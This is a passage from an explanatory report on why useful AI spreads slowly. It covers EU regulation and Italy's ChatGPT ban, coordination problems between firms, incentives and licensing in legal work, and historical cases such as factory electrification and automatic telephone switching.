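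### How far this carries over to AI

AI companies must also obey the GDPR, so some of this evidence applies directly to AI. A start-up that builds a consumer product on another company's AI model resembles the app developers and young ventures in these studies, because it has little money for lawyers and may depend on personal data.

Other parts of the GDPR experience apply less well to AI. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act cover a limited set of uses, such as hiring and credit. The GDPR also hurt advertising, which supplied about two thirds of app revenue. AI companies that charge subscriptions have less to lose from limits on tracking. Companies with valuable enough products will also pay costs that would have made a free torch app not worth offering.

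Jia and colleagues warn against applying their results to other privacy laws, let alone AI laws. California's law, for example, lets firms collect data unless the customer objects, while the GDPR often requires them to ask first.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a large scale to train its models. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. France and Spain left ChatGPT available under the same law, the GDPR, so the countries differed in how they enforced it.

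Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban by comparing about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Their total activity did not measurably change.

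Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers and adds Spain to the comparison. It found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days of the ban, though Italian programmers did resolve fewer of the bugs and requests that users report. Less experienced programmers produced more during the ban, perhaps because the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave them faulty code that they could not correct. Newer models write much better code, so a ban today might well reduce beginners' output.

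*Beyond Code* (2025) covers sixteen weeks, a better basis for judging software projects than the four days before Easter. It tracks about 88,000 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal. Access to ChatGPT raised their productivity, measured by new projects and changes to code, by an estimated 6.4%. New projects alone rose by about 10% after Italy's ban ended.

Many Italians got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% that week. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so the ban probably restricted office workers more than people at home. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The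 estimates therefore measure the effect of losing one AI tool while substitutes were available.

The ban also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms. An earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban.

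That 9% is too large to come only from the work lost in April 2023. If a firm is worth fifteen times its annual profit, losing a month's profit should cut its value by about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or similar bans elsewhere, or something else may have hurt the same firms that month.

### Products that reached the EU late

Companies have also held products back without any ban. The table lists five well-known cases and the month each product opened to the public.

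| Product | United States | EU | Gap | Company's explanation | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Talks with privacy regulators | Google added dozens of languages in the same update |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None at launch | A young company with few staff |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Complex European rules | Meta opened other countries in stages too |
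| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | French, German, Italian and Spanish versions arrived at the same time |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Extra engineering for the same law | Apple opposes the law and gains from blaming it |

The median gap in these cases is five months. They made the news because the product was late, so they don't show how long a typical AI product takes to reach Europe. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the US and Europe in the same month, August 2025.

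Comparing iPhones with Macs gives a rough test of Apple's claim that the Digital Markets Act delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU, because the act imposed duties on Apple's iPhone software but not on its Mac software. From October 2024, people in the EU could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac set to American English, while people with iPhones had to wait. Language cannot explain that difference, so the law probably did cause the delay, though Apple may have waited partly to put pressure on the European Commission.

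At least some of Meta's delay came from an ordinary staged rollout. The assistant reached its first countries outside the United States in April 2024, seven months after its American launch. Britain, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, got the assistant that October, five months before the EU did. The text of the privacy law therefore can't explain the whole delay, although the way regulators applied it might.

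Separation has been more lasting in China. Fritz and Giardini record that OpenAI left the country and that Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store in response to new rules.

### Do people in the EU use AI less?

Other differences between countries can outweigh whatever effect EU rules have on chatbot use. Microsoft estimated from its own usage data that about 28% of working-age Americans used AI in late 2025, compared with about 44% in France and in Ireland, both of which are under EU rules.

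Microsoft's figure for China was about 16%, but China's official internet survey had already counted 515 million users of generative AI that June, more than a third of the population. Microsoft is an American company, so its data probably miss much of what people do with Chinese products. Neither source is good enough to rank China against the EU.

Figures for firms are harder still to compare across the Atlantic. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten employees, while the main American survey includes smaller firms and covers only AI use in the past two weeks. Comparisons within the EU avoid this problem. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, ranging from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, although both countries are subject to the same AI Act and GDPR. Danish firms are on average richer and already use more digital technology, and a larger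 share of Danes have the skills to work with it.

Counts of users would also miss differences in what firms use AI for. An EU firm that uses a chatbot for emails but avoids automated hiring systems would count as a user, and so would an American rival that has installed such a system, even if regulation had caused that difference.

### Can rules increase the use of AI?

Supporters of regulation reply that people are more willing to use a technology they trust. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool sooner if an independent body has checked it and the law settles who pays for a mistake. Bengio and colleagues say more generally that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption. Regulation would raise use only if it prevented enough of those failures to make up for its own costs.

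The GDPR offers only indirect evidence. Demirer and colleagues cite one study that found the data firms still held became more valuable to advertisers, and another that found firms became better at targeting their offers. Customers who agree to share their data may be more useful to a firm than customers who never had a choice. The University of Oxford researchers note that app downloads were about 16% higher in the last quarter of 2018 than a year earlier, even though there were fewer apps. But smartphone ownership was also growing, so the increase does not show that the GDPR made people trust apps more.

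The case that clear rules do less damage than vague ones is somewhat stronger. The GDPR requires firms to take "appropriate" security measures without specifying them. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors pulled back less than foreign ones partly because they better understood how their own authorities would enforce the law. If so, uncertainty caused some of the lost investment, and regulators could have recovered it by giving better guidance without changing the level of protection.

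### Months or years?

The effects known to have ended lasted between a few days and a year and a half. Italian programmers were releasing software at their usual rate again within days, while the ban was still in force. All five products in the table eventually reached the EU. But models are improving so fast that even a five-month wait can temporarily leave users far behind.

The GDPR's effects on firms lasted longer. EU venture deals had not fully recovered by the end of 2019, and EU firms were still storing much less data two years after the law took effect. A start-up that fails to find an investor may never exist. If another company later sells something similar, customers suffer only a delay, but that company may be American or Chinese.

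## Which incentives keep useful AI out of use?

Useful AI can go unused even where it is legal, because the people who would have to change would be worse off if they did. Some would be worse off only because others haven't changed yet, so they need only a way to change together. Others would be worse off whatever anyone else did, because they would bear the burdens of AI while someone else got the benefits.

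### Ten firms that would all gain

Suppose ten firms in a supply chain, including a parts maker, a haulier and a retailer, could each switch to a shared system that lets AI plan orders and deliveries along the whole chain. Switching costs a firm 6. A firm that switches gains 1 for every firm on the system, including itself, and a firm that doesn't switch gains nothing.

A firm that converts alone gains 1 and pays 6, so it loses 5. If all ten firms convert, each gains 10 and still pays 6, for a net gain of 4.

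| Other firms that convert | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for a firm that joins them | −5 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |

A firm therefore converts only if it expects at least five others to do so, and it breaks even if exactly five do. It is stable for no firms to convert or for all of them to convert, because in either case a firm that changed course alone would be worse off. Each of the ten managers may be right to wait, even if they all know that converting together would be profitable.

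Better AI doesn't necessarily lead firms to convert. If the gain doubled to 2 for every converted firm, the group would gain 140 instead of 40 by converting together, but a firm that converted alone would still lose 4. Starting would be easier because it would take only three firms that trusted one another, rather than six, to convert without a loss. A firm would convert without waiting for others only if the gain exceeded 6.

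The problem is harder if firms that stay out also benefit, perhaps because converted suppliers deliver more reliably to everyone. Converting then raises a firm's benefit by only 1 and costs it 6, so each firm prefers to let the other nine pay. Firms would break an agreement to convert together unless someone enforced it.

### Makers and users who wait for each other

In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a similar failure between the makers of a general-purpose technology and its users. An improvement might cost a developer 10 million and be worth 15 million to its customers. If the developer can collect only 8 million in fees, it won't make the improvement.

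Companies that use AI also create benefits they aren't paid for. An insurer that learns to settle claims with AI enlarges the market for better models, which helps the developer and, once those models arrive, banks and shipping companies too. None of them pays the insurer for its experiments, so it runs fewer than would be best for the group. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary buying and selling can produce "too little, too late" innovation.

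With AI, the shortfall is probably on the users' side. In a briefing for a policy forum, Brookings (2026) observes that the most advanced AI is becoming more capable faster than organisations are changing. Developers have a reason to cover some of their customers' costs, as OpenAI does when it sends engineers to John Deere.

### One tool or a whole system

Departments within a firm can also hold one another back. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models AI as a prediction tool and finds that relying on it makes a firm's decisions vary more. A shop that always ordered 60 crates a week might, with a good forecast, order 40 one week and 90 the next. If the warehouse still has staff and shelves for 60, it will have too much of both in the first week and too little in the second.

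A firm can avoid coordination problems by keeping its departments independent, for example with enough spare warehouse space to absorb any order. It can then easily swap one tool for another, but it gives up the gains from departments working closely together. Agrawal and colleagues show that when a firm can coordinate its decisions, AI can spread further as part of a redesigned system than as a replacement for single tasks.

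System-wide AI will probably appear first inside large companies that own several steps of their supply chain, because a chief executive can order the buyers and the warehouse to change at the same time. Nobody can give that order to ten independent firms. But the model doesn't measure how often firms manage such a redesign, and Brookings says adopting AI is likely to cause coordination problems inside firms.

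### Costs for one person, gains for another

Liability often falls on whoever adopts AI. Two law firms in a California insurance lawsuit filed a brief that cited cases AI had invented. In May 2025 the retired judge handling the lawsuit's evidence disputes ordered the firms to pay about $31,000, while the companies that made the AI tools paid nothing.

Suppose an AI tool saves $2,000 per legal case, with $1,800 going to the client and $200 to the lawyer. If one case in 200 contains an error that costs the lawyer $50,000, errors cost the lawyer an average of $250 per case. The lawyer would lose $50 per case by using the tool and so declines it, although the lawyer and client together would gain $1,750. Brookings reports the same hesitation in other work where mistakes carry legal, safety or reputational risks. Abolishing the liability would be a poor remedy, because liability gives lawyers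 a reason to check their citations. Sharing it with developers might work better where developers can prevent errors more cheaply than lawyers can.

Hourly billing can reduce the income of people who work faster. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour earns $4,000 from a ten-hour task. If AI cuts the task to four hours, the fee falls to $1,600 unless the lawyer finds other work to fill the time. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a guideline on fees, and according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, the association has told lawyers not to bill for the time AI saves them or the time they spend learning a new AI tool. This protects clients from paying for work nobody did, but lawyers who bill by the hour must learn the tool on unpaid time and then earn less from each task it speeds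 up.

Even so, hourly billing hasn't stopped law firms from buying AI. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that law firms' investment in knowledge management has risen 37.2% since 2021. Clio, which sells software to law firms, even found that AI is raising billable hours, according to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026). A firm that charges a fixed fee benefits from any time it saves, and in Britain a growing share of legal work is charged at fixed or value-based fees, according to LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026).

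Employees may use AI but hide it. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, over half of employees said they concealed their use of AI and presented its work as their own. They have some reason to hide it, since in experiments that Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll published the same year, people judged workers who used AI to be lazier and less competent than workers who got other kinds of help. An employee who admits that AI saves them time may also get more work, or lose the job. Secret use helps the employee, but a manager can't reorganise a department around time savings that nobody reports.

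Unions and established firms may resist AI because they would lose from it even if everyone adopted it. The contract that dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. The dockworkers are better off with the ban, so this isn't a coordination failure. Employers can sometimes buy workers' consent. In 1960 shipping companies on the West Coast persuaded dockworkers to accept new machinery by paying into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

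### Who may give legal advice

Lawyers face most of these incentives at once. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish what lawyers produce, such as briefs and contracts, from what clients want, such as the end of a dispute. They argue that AI can make briefs much cheaper without reducing the cost of ending a dispute. The three bottlenecks they name are rules on who may practise law, opposing sides that both use AI, and the need for human involvement.

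In most of the United States, only a licensed lawyer may apply legal knowledge to another person's circumstances. Curl and colleagues give the example of people sued by debt collectors, more than 70% of whom lose because they never respond. New York offers a tick-box form, but one box asks whether the defendant wishes to invoke "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The court agreed in 2022, but an appeals court threw out that protection in September 2025 because it thought the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. A nonprofit that offered an AI tool for the same form would run a similar risk of prosecution.

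Developers of general chatbots may also face legal risk. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over a woman who had settled a disability claim. It alleges that she later dismissed her lawyer with ChatGPT's encouragement and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 court filings. Nippon Life is seeking $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The case was still pending when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described the arguments. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon Life responds that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. A ruling for the insurer would give every developer a reason to make its chatbot refuse legal questions.

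So far, though, licensing rules have done little to stop people from using AI in court. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. People without a lawyer brought about 11% of cases for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, the share with AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The rules seem to deter specialised services, which a regulator can easily identify and fine, more than they deter people from asking a general chatbot.

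AI may not have caused the whole rise. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt and defaults have also increased, and that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the last deep recession. But hardship alone probably doesn't explain the recent rise, which is much larger. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, while cases with lawyers fell slightly.

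Cohen-Sasson compared court complaints that people filed without a lawyer and that looked AI-written with other self-represented complaints from the same period. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged cases and 53.6% of the rest, and the AI-flagged cases didn't win more often. This doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case, because people whom lawyers had turned away for having weak claims may have been more likely to use a chatbot. AI models have also improved a lot since most of these cases began.

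Supporters of licensing say it protects clients from bad advice. Utah and Arizona tested this by letting companies that lawyers don't own offer legal services, and Utah also waived some limits on who may give advice. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since clients often can't judge legal work even afterwards. Lawyers and business groups asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the experiments. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorised providers grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court tightened its requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. Licensing can be a serious barrier, but a state court can remove much of it if it's willing to act despite lawyers' objections.

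### When both sides have AI

The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side's lawyers do more or better work. Curl and colleagues expect that when both sides use AI, they will produce more work but neither will gain an advantage over the other.

The savings can disappear, as in this simple model. Two sides fight over $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages the two produce, x/(x + y). If V is the amount at stake and c is the cost of a page, each side does best by producing V/(4c) pages. It therefore spends V/4, or $25,000, whatever a page costs. At $250 a page, each side writes 100 pages. If AI cuts the cost to $25, each writes 1,000 pages but still spends $25,000 and has an even chance of winning.

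Neither side can safely refuse AI, because a side that had it when the other did not would win about 91% of the time. So in this case both sides adopt useful AI, but as a group they gain nothing from it.

The model exaggerates how much effort matters, because facts and law also decide real cases. Curl and colleagues rely on a historical parallel with discovery, the process in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. Computers made documents much easier to search, but they also created far more documents, which each side could demand or use to overwhelm the other. The average yearly cost of major litigation for America's 200 largest companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page that appeared at trial.

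These figures come from companies and lawyers with an interest in limiting discovery, and costs could have risen because the lawsuits were bigger. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to say what digitisation caused. The evidence does at least show that cheaper searching didn't automatically make litigation cheap.

The argument fails where one side currently does nothing. A debtor who returns a completed form instead of ignoring a lawsuit may avoid losing automatically, and the debt collector can't fully cancel that benefit with extra drafting. The argument also doesn't apply to wills, which have no opposing side. It applies partly to contracts, because negotiators compete over terms but can also find terms that suit both sides. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, and one legal scholar attributes the growth to new risks that were worth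 covering.

Courts can also limit how much work each side puts into a case. If the judge in the example allowed each side only 100 pages, AI would cut each side's spending from $25,000 to $2,500 without changing the odds of winning. Many courts already limit the length of filings. Limits on the number of motions or document requests could save clients money in the same way, though they might exclude important evidence.

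### Where people insist on a person

Without such limits, the judge in the example has 2,000 pages to read instead of 200. Shah and Levy found signs of this pressure. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, counting motions, responses and orders, and they were not ending any sooner.

Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few for decades. Curl and colleagues cite law professor Yonathan Arbel's rough estimate that AI could increase litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that even moving all civil legal aid money to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

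Lawyers' own rules may require human involvement too. A proposed Florida Bar opinion would prohibit AI agents from questioning witnesses under oath before trial, negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026). A final vote is likely in spring 2027. The proposal would protect clients from unsupervised software, but it could also protect the incomes of the lawyers who vote on it.

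AI could help judges read faster. An early report from Brazil suggests that courts there are closing cases more quickly with it, but that lawyers are also opening them more quickly. People might also decide they don't need a human involved. Most people already accept privacy policies without reading them, and two companies could agree to let an AI arbitrator settle a dispute, although scholars disagree on whether American arbitration law allows it. Replacing judges is harder, because the US Constitution probably requires federal judges to be human.

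Curl and colleagues acknowledge that their case for human involvement rests on values and is not a prediction about what people will accept. Of the three bottlenecks, this one depends least on how good AI becomes. It could last as long as people want a human to decide, but it could disappear quickly for small disputes in which they would rather have a fast answer.

### What has ended such failures elsewhere

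An outsider could get all ten firms to convert for much less than the 60 that converting costs them. It could pay the first firm 5 to cover its loss, the second 4, and so on down to 1 for the fifth. The sixth would break even without help, and the rest would gain by following. The payments total 15, and the ten firms together gain 40 from converting.

A believable guarantee could cost even less. An insurer could promise to cover any firm's loss if too few others converted. All ten could then safely go ahead, and the insurer would pay nothing. Insurance can also ease the fear of liability. In the nineteenth century, American insurers began to inspect the steam boilers they covered, so a factory owner could pass on part of the risk of an explosion and learn whether the boiler was safe. Some insurers have moved in the opposite direction with AI. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms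 have let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

With *standards*, firms know which system the others will use. By the 1880s most railways in the American South had a wider track than those in the North, and no company wanted to change alone. They agreed on a common width and converted about 13,000 miles of track over two days in 1886. The economist Daniel Gross found that freight then moved from steamships to the railways, but prices didn't fall, because the companies were also colluding on what to charge. Customers may therefore gain little from coordination among firms that don't compete.

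Standards for managing AI risk include a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that auditors can check firms against. Such standards could save each buyer from having to investigate each seller, but Brookings finds little evidence so far that they speed up adoption. Even with a standard, a firm that converts alone still takes a loss unless the standard makes converting much cheaper.

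*Large buyers* can supply enough demand to get a technology started. In the early 1960s the American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that US companies made, years before there was much of a civilian market. Large clients may similarly push law firms to change hourly billing. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi are asking their outside lawyers why faster work hasn't brought lower bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). Banks have much more power to change how lawyers charge than someone who needs one divorce, because they can move their business to another firm or give more of it to their own lawyers.

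*Mandates* remove the need to guess what others will do. In the 1950s few American televisions could receive the new ultra-high-frequency channels, so few broadcasters used them, and manufacturers saw little reason to add the tuners. Congress resolved this with a 1962 law that let regulators require the tuners in every new set. A mandate works even when firms would rather let others pay, but it can also force everyone into a bad investment. If each of the ten firms gained only 0.5 for every firm that converted, a mandate to convert would leave each one worse off by 1.

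## Why have industries taken decades to absorb earlier technologies?

Even a firm that faces no legal barriers and doesn't have to wait for partners can take decades to gain much from a new technology, because it first has to reorganize its own work.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in a 1990 essay, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that electricity's effect on productivity had once been just as hard to see in the statistics. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

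### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and that the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

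At first, electric motors simply took the steam engine's place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but its weavers worked much as before.

Some new factories of the 1890s used *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Managers could then shut down one department without stopping the others. *Unit drive* gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Most engineers at the time advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while a group-drive motor only had to meet the group's average demand plus a margin.

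Cheaper power was a minor benefit of electrifying factories. Energy made up about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a factory that cut its coal use by a quarter saved less than 1% of those costs. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work required, and cranes could move through the space where belts had hung. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Firms pleased with their motors were probably the most likely to report, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

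The table shows the spread of motors alongside growth in manufacturing output per hour. The data on motors come from Devine and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 12% |
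| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from 5% to 50%, but productivity grew no faster than before, so an observer in 1919 could reasonably have concluded that electricity made little difference.

### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory makes a product for 85 in wages, materials and fuel, and its owner paid for the building long ago. A new electric factory could make it for 70, but the building and machines would add 25, bringing the total to 95. The owner saves money by keeping the old factory until it wears out. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so it chooses the electric one. Unit drive therefore spread quickly in the 1920s, when firms were building many new plants.

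The real price of electricity also fell substantially only after about 1914, as large regional power companies replaced small local ones. Horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply that factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but for only 36% in 1929.

Studies cited in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) attribute only a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s to electrification. Employers were also adopting the assembly line, and rising wages gave them a new reason to save labour. Mass immigration from Europe had ended during the First World War, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% relative to prices in a decade.

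Damron tested this explanation on individual factories, using reports from 714 North Carolina cotton mills. The share that used electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified increased their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Extra machines and power explained little of the gain, which suggests that reorganisation mattered more. Mills that ran entirely on electricity also outproduced those that combined it with steam or water, though better-managed mills may have been more likely to electrify fully.

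Other North Carolina manufacturers were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 km of a hydropower plant or belonged to a corporation, which could usually raise more money. Many factories therefore went without electricity because they lacked a power line or capital, even if their owners knew how they would use it.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why the change took so long.

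For almost thirty years, automatic telephone switches were not good enough. AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found no worthwhile savings, and they did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about a decade later. In 1917 AT&T began advising its local companies to install them in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. AT&T's first dial service opened in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

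AT&T could not simply swap operators for machines, because it had built the rest of the business around what operators did.

| How the manual system worked | What AT&T had to change |
|---|---|
| Callers asked for an exchange by name | It put letters on the dial so that callers could spell the name, and issued new numbers and directories |
| Operators timed calls and wrote billing tickets | It found other ways to monitor calls |
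| Operators helped callers who were lost or in trouble | It reorganised information and emergency services |
| Customers only had to speak | It supplied new handsets and taught people to dial, through newspapers, radio and cinemas |
| Wages were the main cost that varied with use | It redid its accounts and needed regulators' approval to change prices |

Each exchange also needed new wiring and sometimes a new building, as well as temporary operators willing to take jobs that would soon disappear.

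These changes explain the early delay better than the later one, since AT&T knew how to make them by the 1920s. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the remaining decades largely to the size of local markets. Manual switching became much harder as a network grew, because the number of possible pairs of callers rose from about half a million in a town with 1,000 subscribers to over a billion in a city with 45,000. Machines therefore saved the most money in cities. In small towns, machines were often not worth the cost until the equipment improved or the town grew.

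AT&T should have found automation easier than most firms. It had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and could order its subsidiaries to cooperate, so it was less exposed to the coordination failures that hold back separate firms. Although monopolies can be under less pressure to move quickly, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave AT&T reasons to automate, because it could use investment in equipment to justify higher prices. Yet some independent telephone companies installed Strowger's system before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock.

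### Arriving sooner but not spreading as far

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data covering 166 countries over two centuries to estimate how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was much shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steamships to less than twenty years for personal computers.

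An adoption lag measures the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, which may come long before most people there use it. Two countries that both got telephones ten years after their invention would have the same lag, even if one eventually installed a telephone in every home and the other only one in each village.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri distinguished how long countries took to adopt a technology from how intensively they then used it. Over two centuries, they found, adoption lags in poor countries had moved closer to those in rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use had widened. In their model, this gap in intensity accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. Cause and effect are hard to separate, though, because poverty also leads people to buy fewer telephones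 and computers.

Shorter lags are therefore good evidence that AI will reach most countries quickly, but poor evidence that those countries will use it heavily.

### Why productivity can fall first

When a firm reorganises, it spends money on training, redesigned procedures and other things that national statistics mostly don't count as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show how this omission can make measured productivity too low or too high.

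Suppose 100 workers produce goods worth 10 million a year. The firm buys an AI system and assigns ten of them to redesign its work for two years. The other 90 produce goods worth 9 million a year, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. But the ten are producing a better way of working. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, valued at its cost of 1 million a year, they would find no fall.

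In the third year, all 100 workers return to production and produce output worth 11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point and 15% above its starting level. The statistics now overstate the firm's improvement, because part of the extra 1.5 million is a return on the 2 million it spent on the redesign. If that investment has to earn 20% a year to be worthwhile, it accounts for 0.4 million of the extra output, which leaves a productivity gain of 11%.

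Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to investments that accompany computer hardware and software in the United States. By the end of 2017, their adjusted level of productivity was 15.9% higher than the official one. They infer the size of the hidden investments from stock market values, so the adjustment would be too large if investors had overvalued the firms. In a 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found small but growing effects for AI.

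### What happened when American factories adopted AI

A fall in measured productivity does not prove that gains will follow. Firms that adopted AI early enough for researchers to track the results provide better evidence. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021, linked to official records on tens of thousands of manufacturers. The surveys predate ChatGPT, and the AI they covered inspected products by camera, forecast sales or predicted when equipment would fail. About 23% of plants used AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

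In the short run, an increase of one standard deviation in a plant's AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, even after McElheran and colleagues controlled for many differences between plants. Using a second method, designed to separate the effect of AI from the kind of plant that adopts it, they estimated the loss at roughly 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having staff with the right skills, and they do not consider it typical. Its size is also a reason to be cautious about the method.

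Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. These are signs of major disruption to production, so the losses were not just an accounting effect like the one in the example above.

Early adopters of AI later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker by 2021. Firms that used more AI also added jobs over four years in which manufacturing employment fell. But these results cover only firms that survived. If AI helped to bankrupt some early adopters, the average gain among the survivors overstates what a firm could expect when it adopted AI.

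Young firms coped best, particularly start-ups that aimed to expand into new products or markets. Older plants accounted for much of the productivity loss. About half of their decline was associated with abandoning management practices that had served them well, such as regular reviews of performance on the factory floor. Older plants may lose more from a redesign because it disrupts ways of working they have spent decades refining.

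McElheran and colleagues do not know the exact year each firm adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can show early losses and later growth but not how many years separate them.

Large companies show a similar pattern in profits but not in productivity. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scored America's largest listed companies on how deeply they had built AI into their operations from 2016 to 2025. Profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption, but revenue per employee did not differ across adoption levels. Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference in margins.

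### Is software on existing networks a fair comparison?

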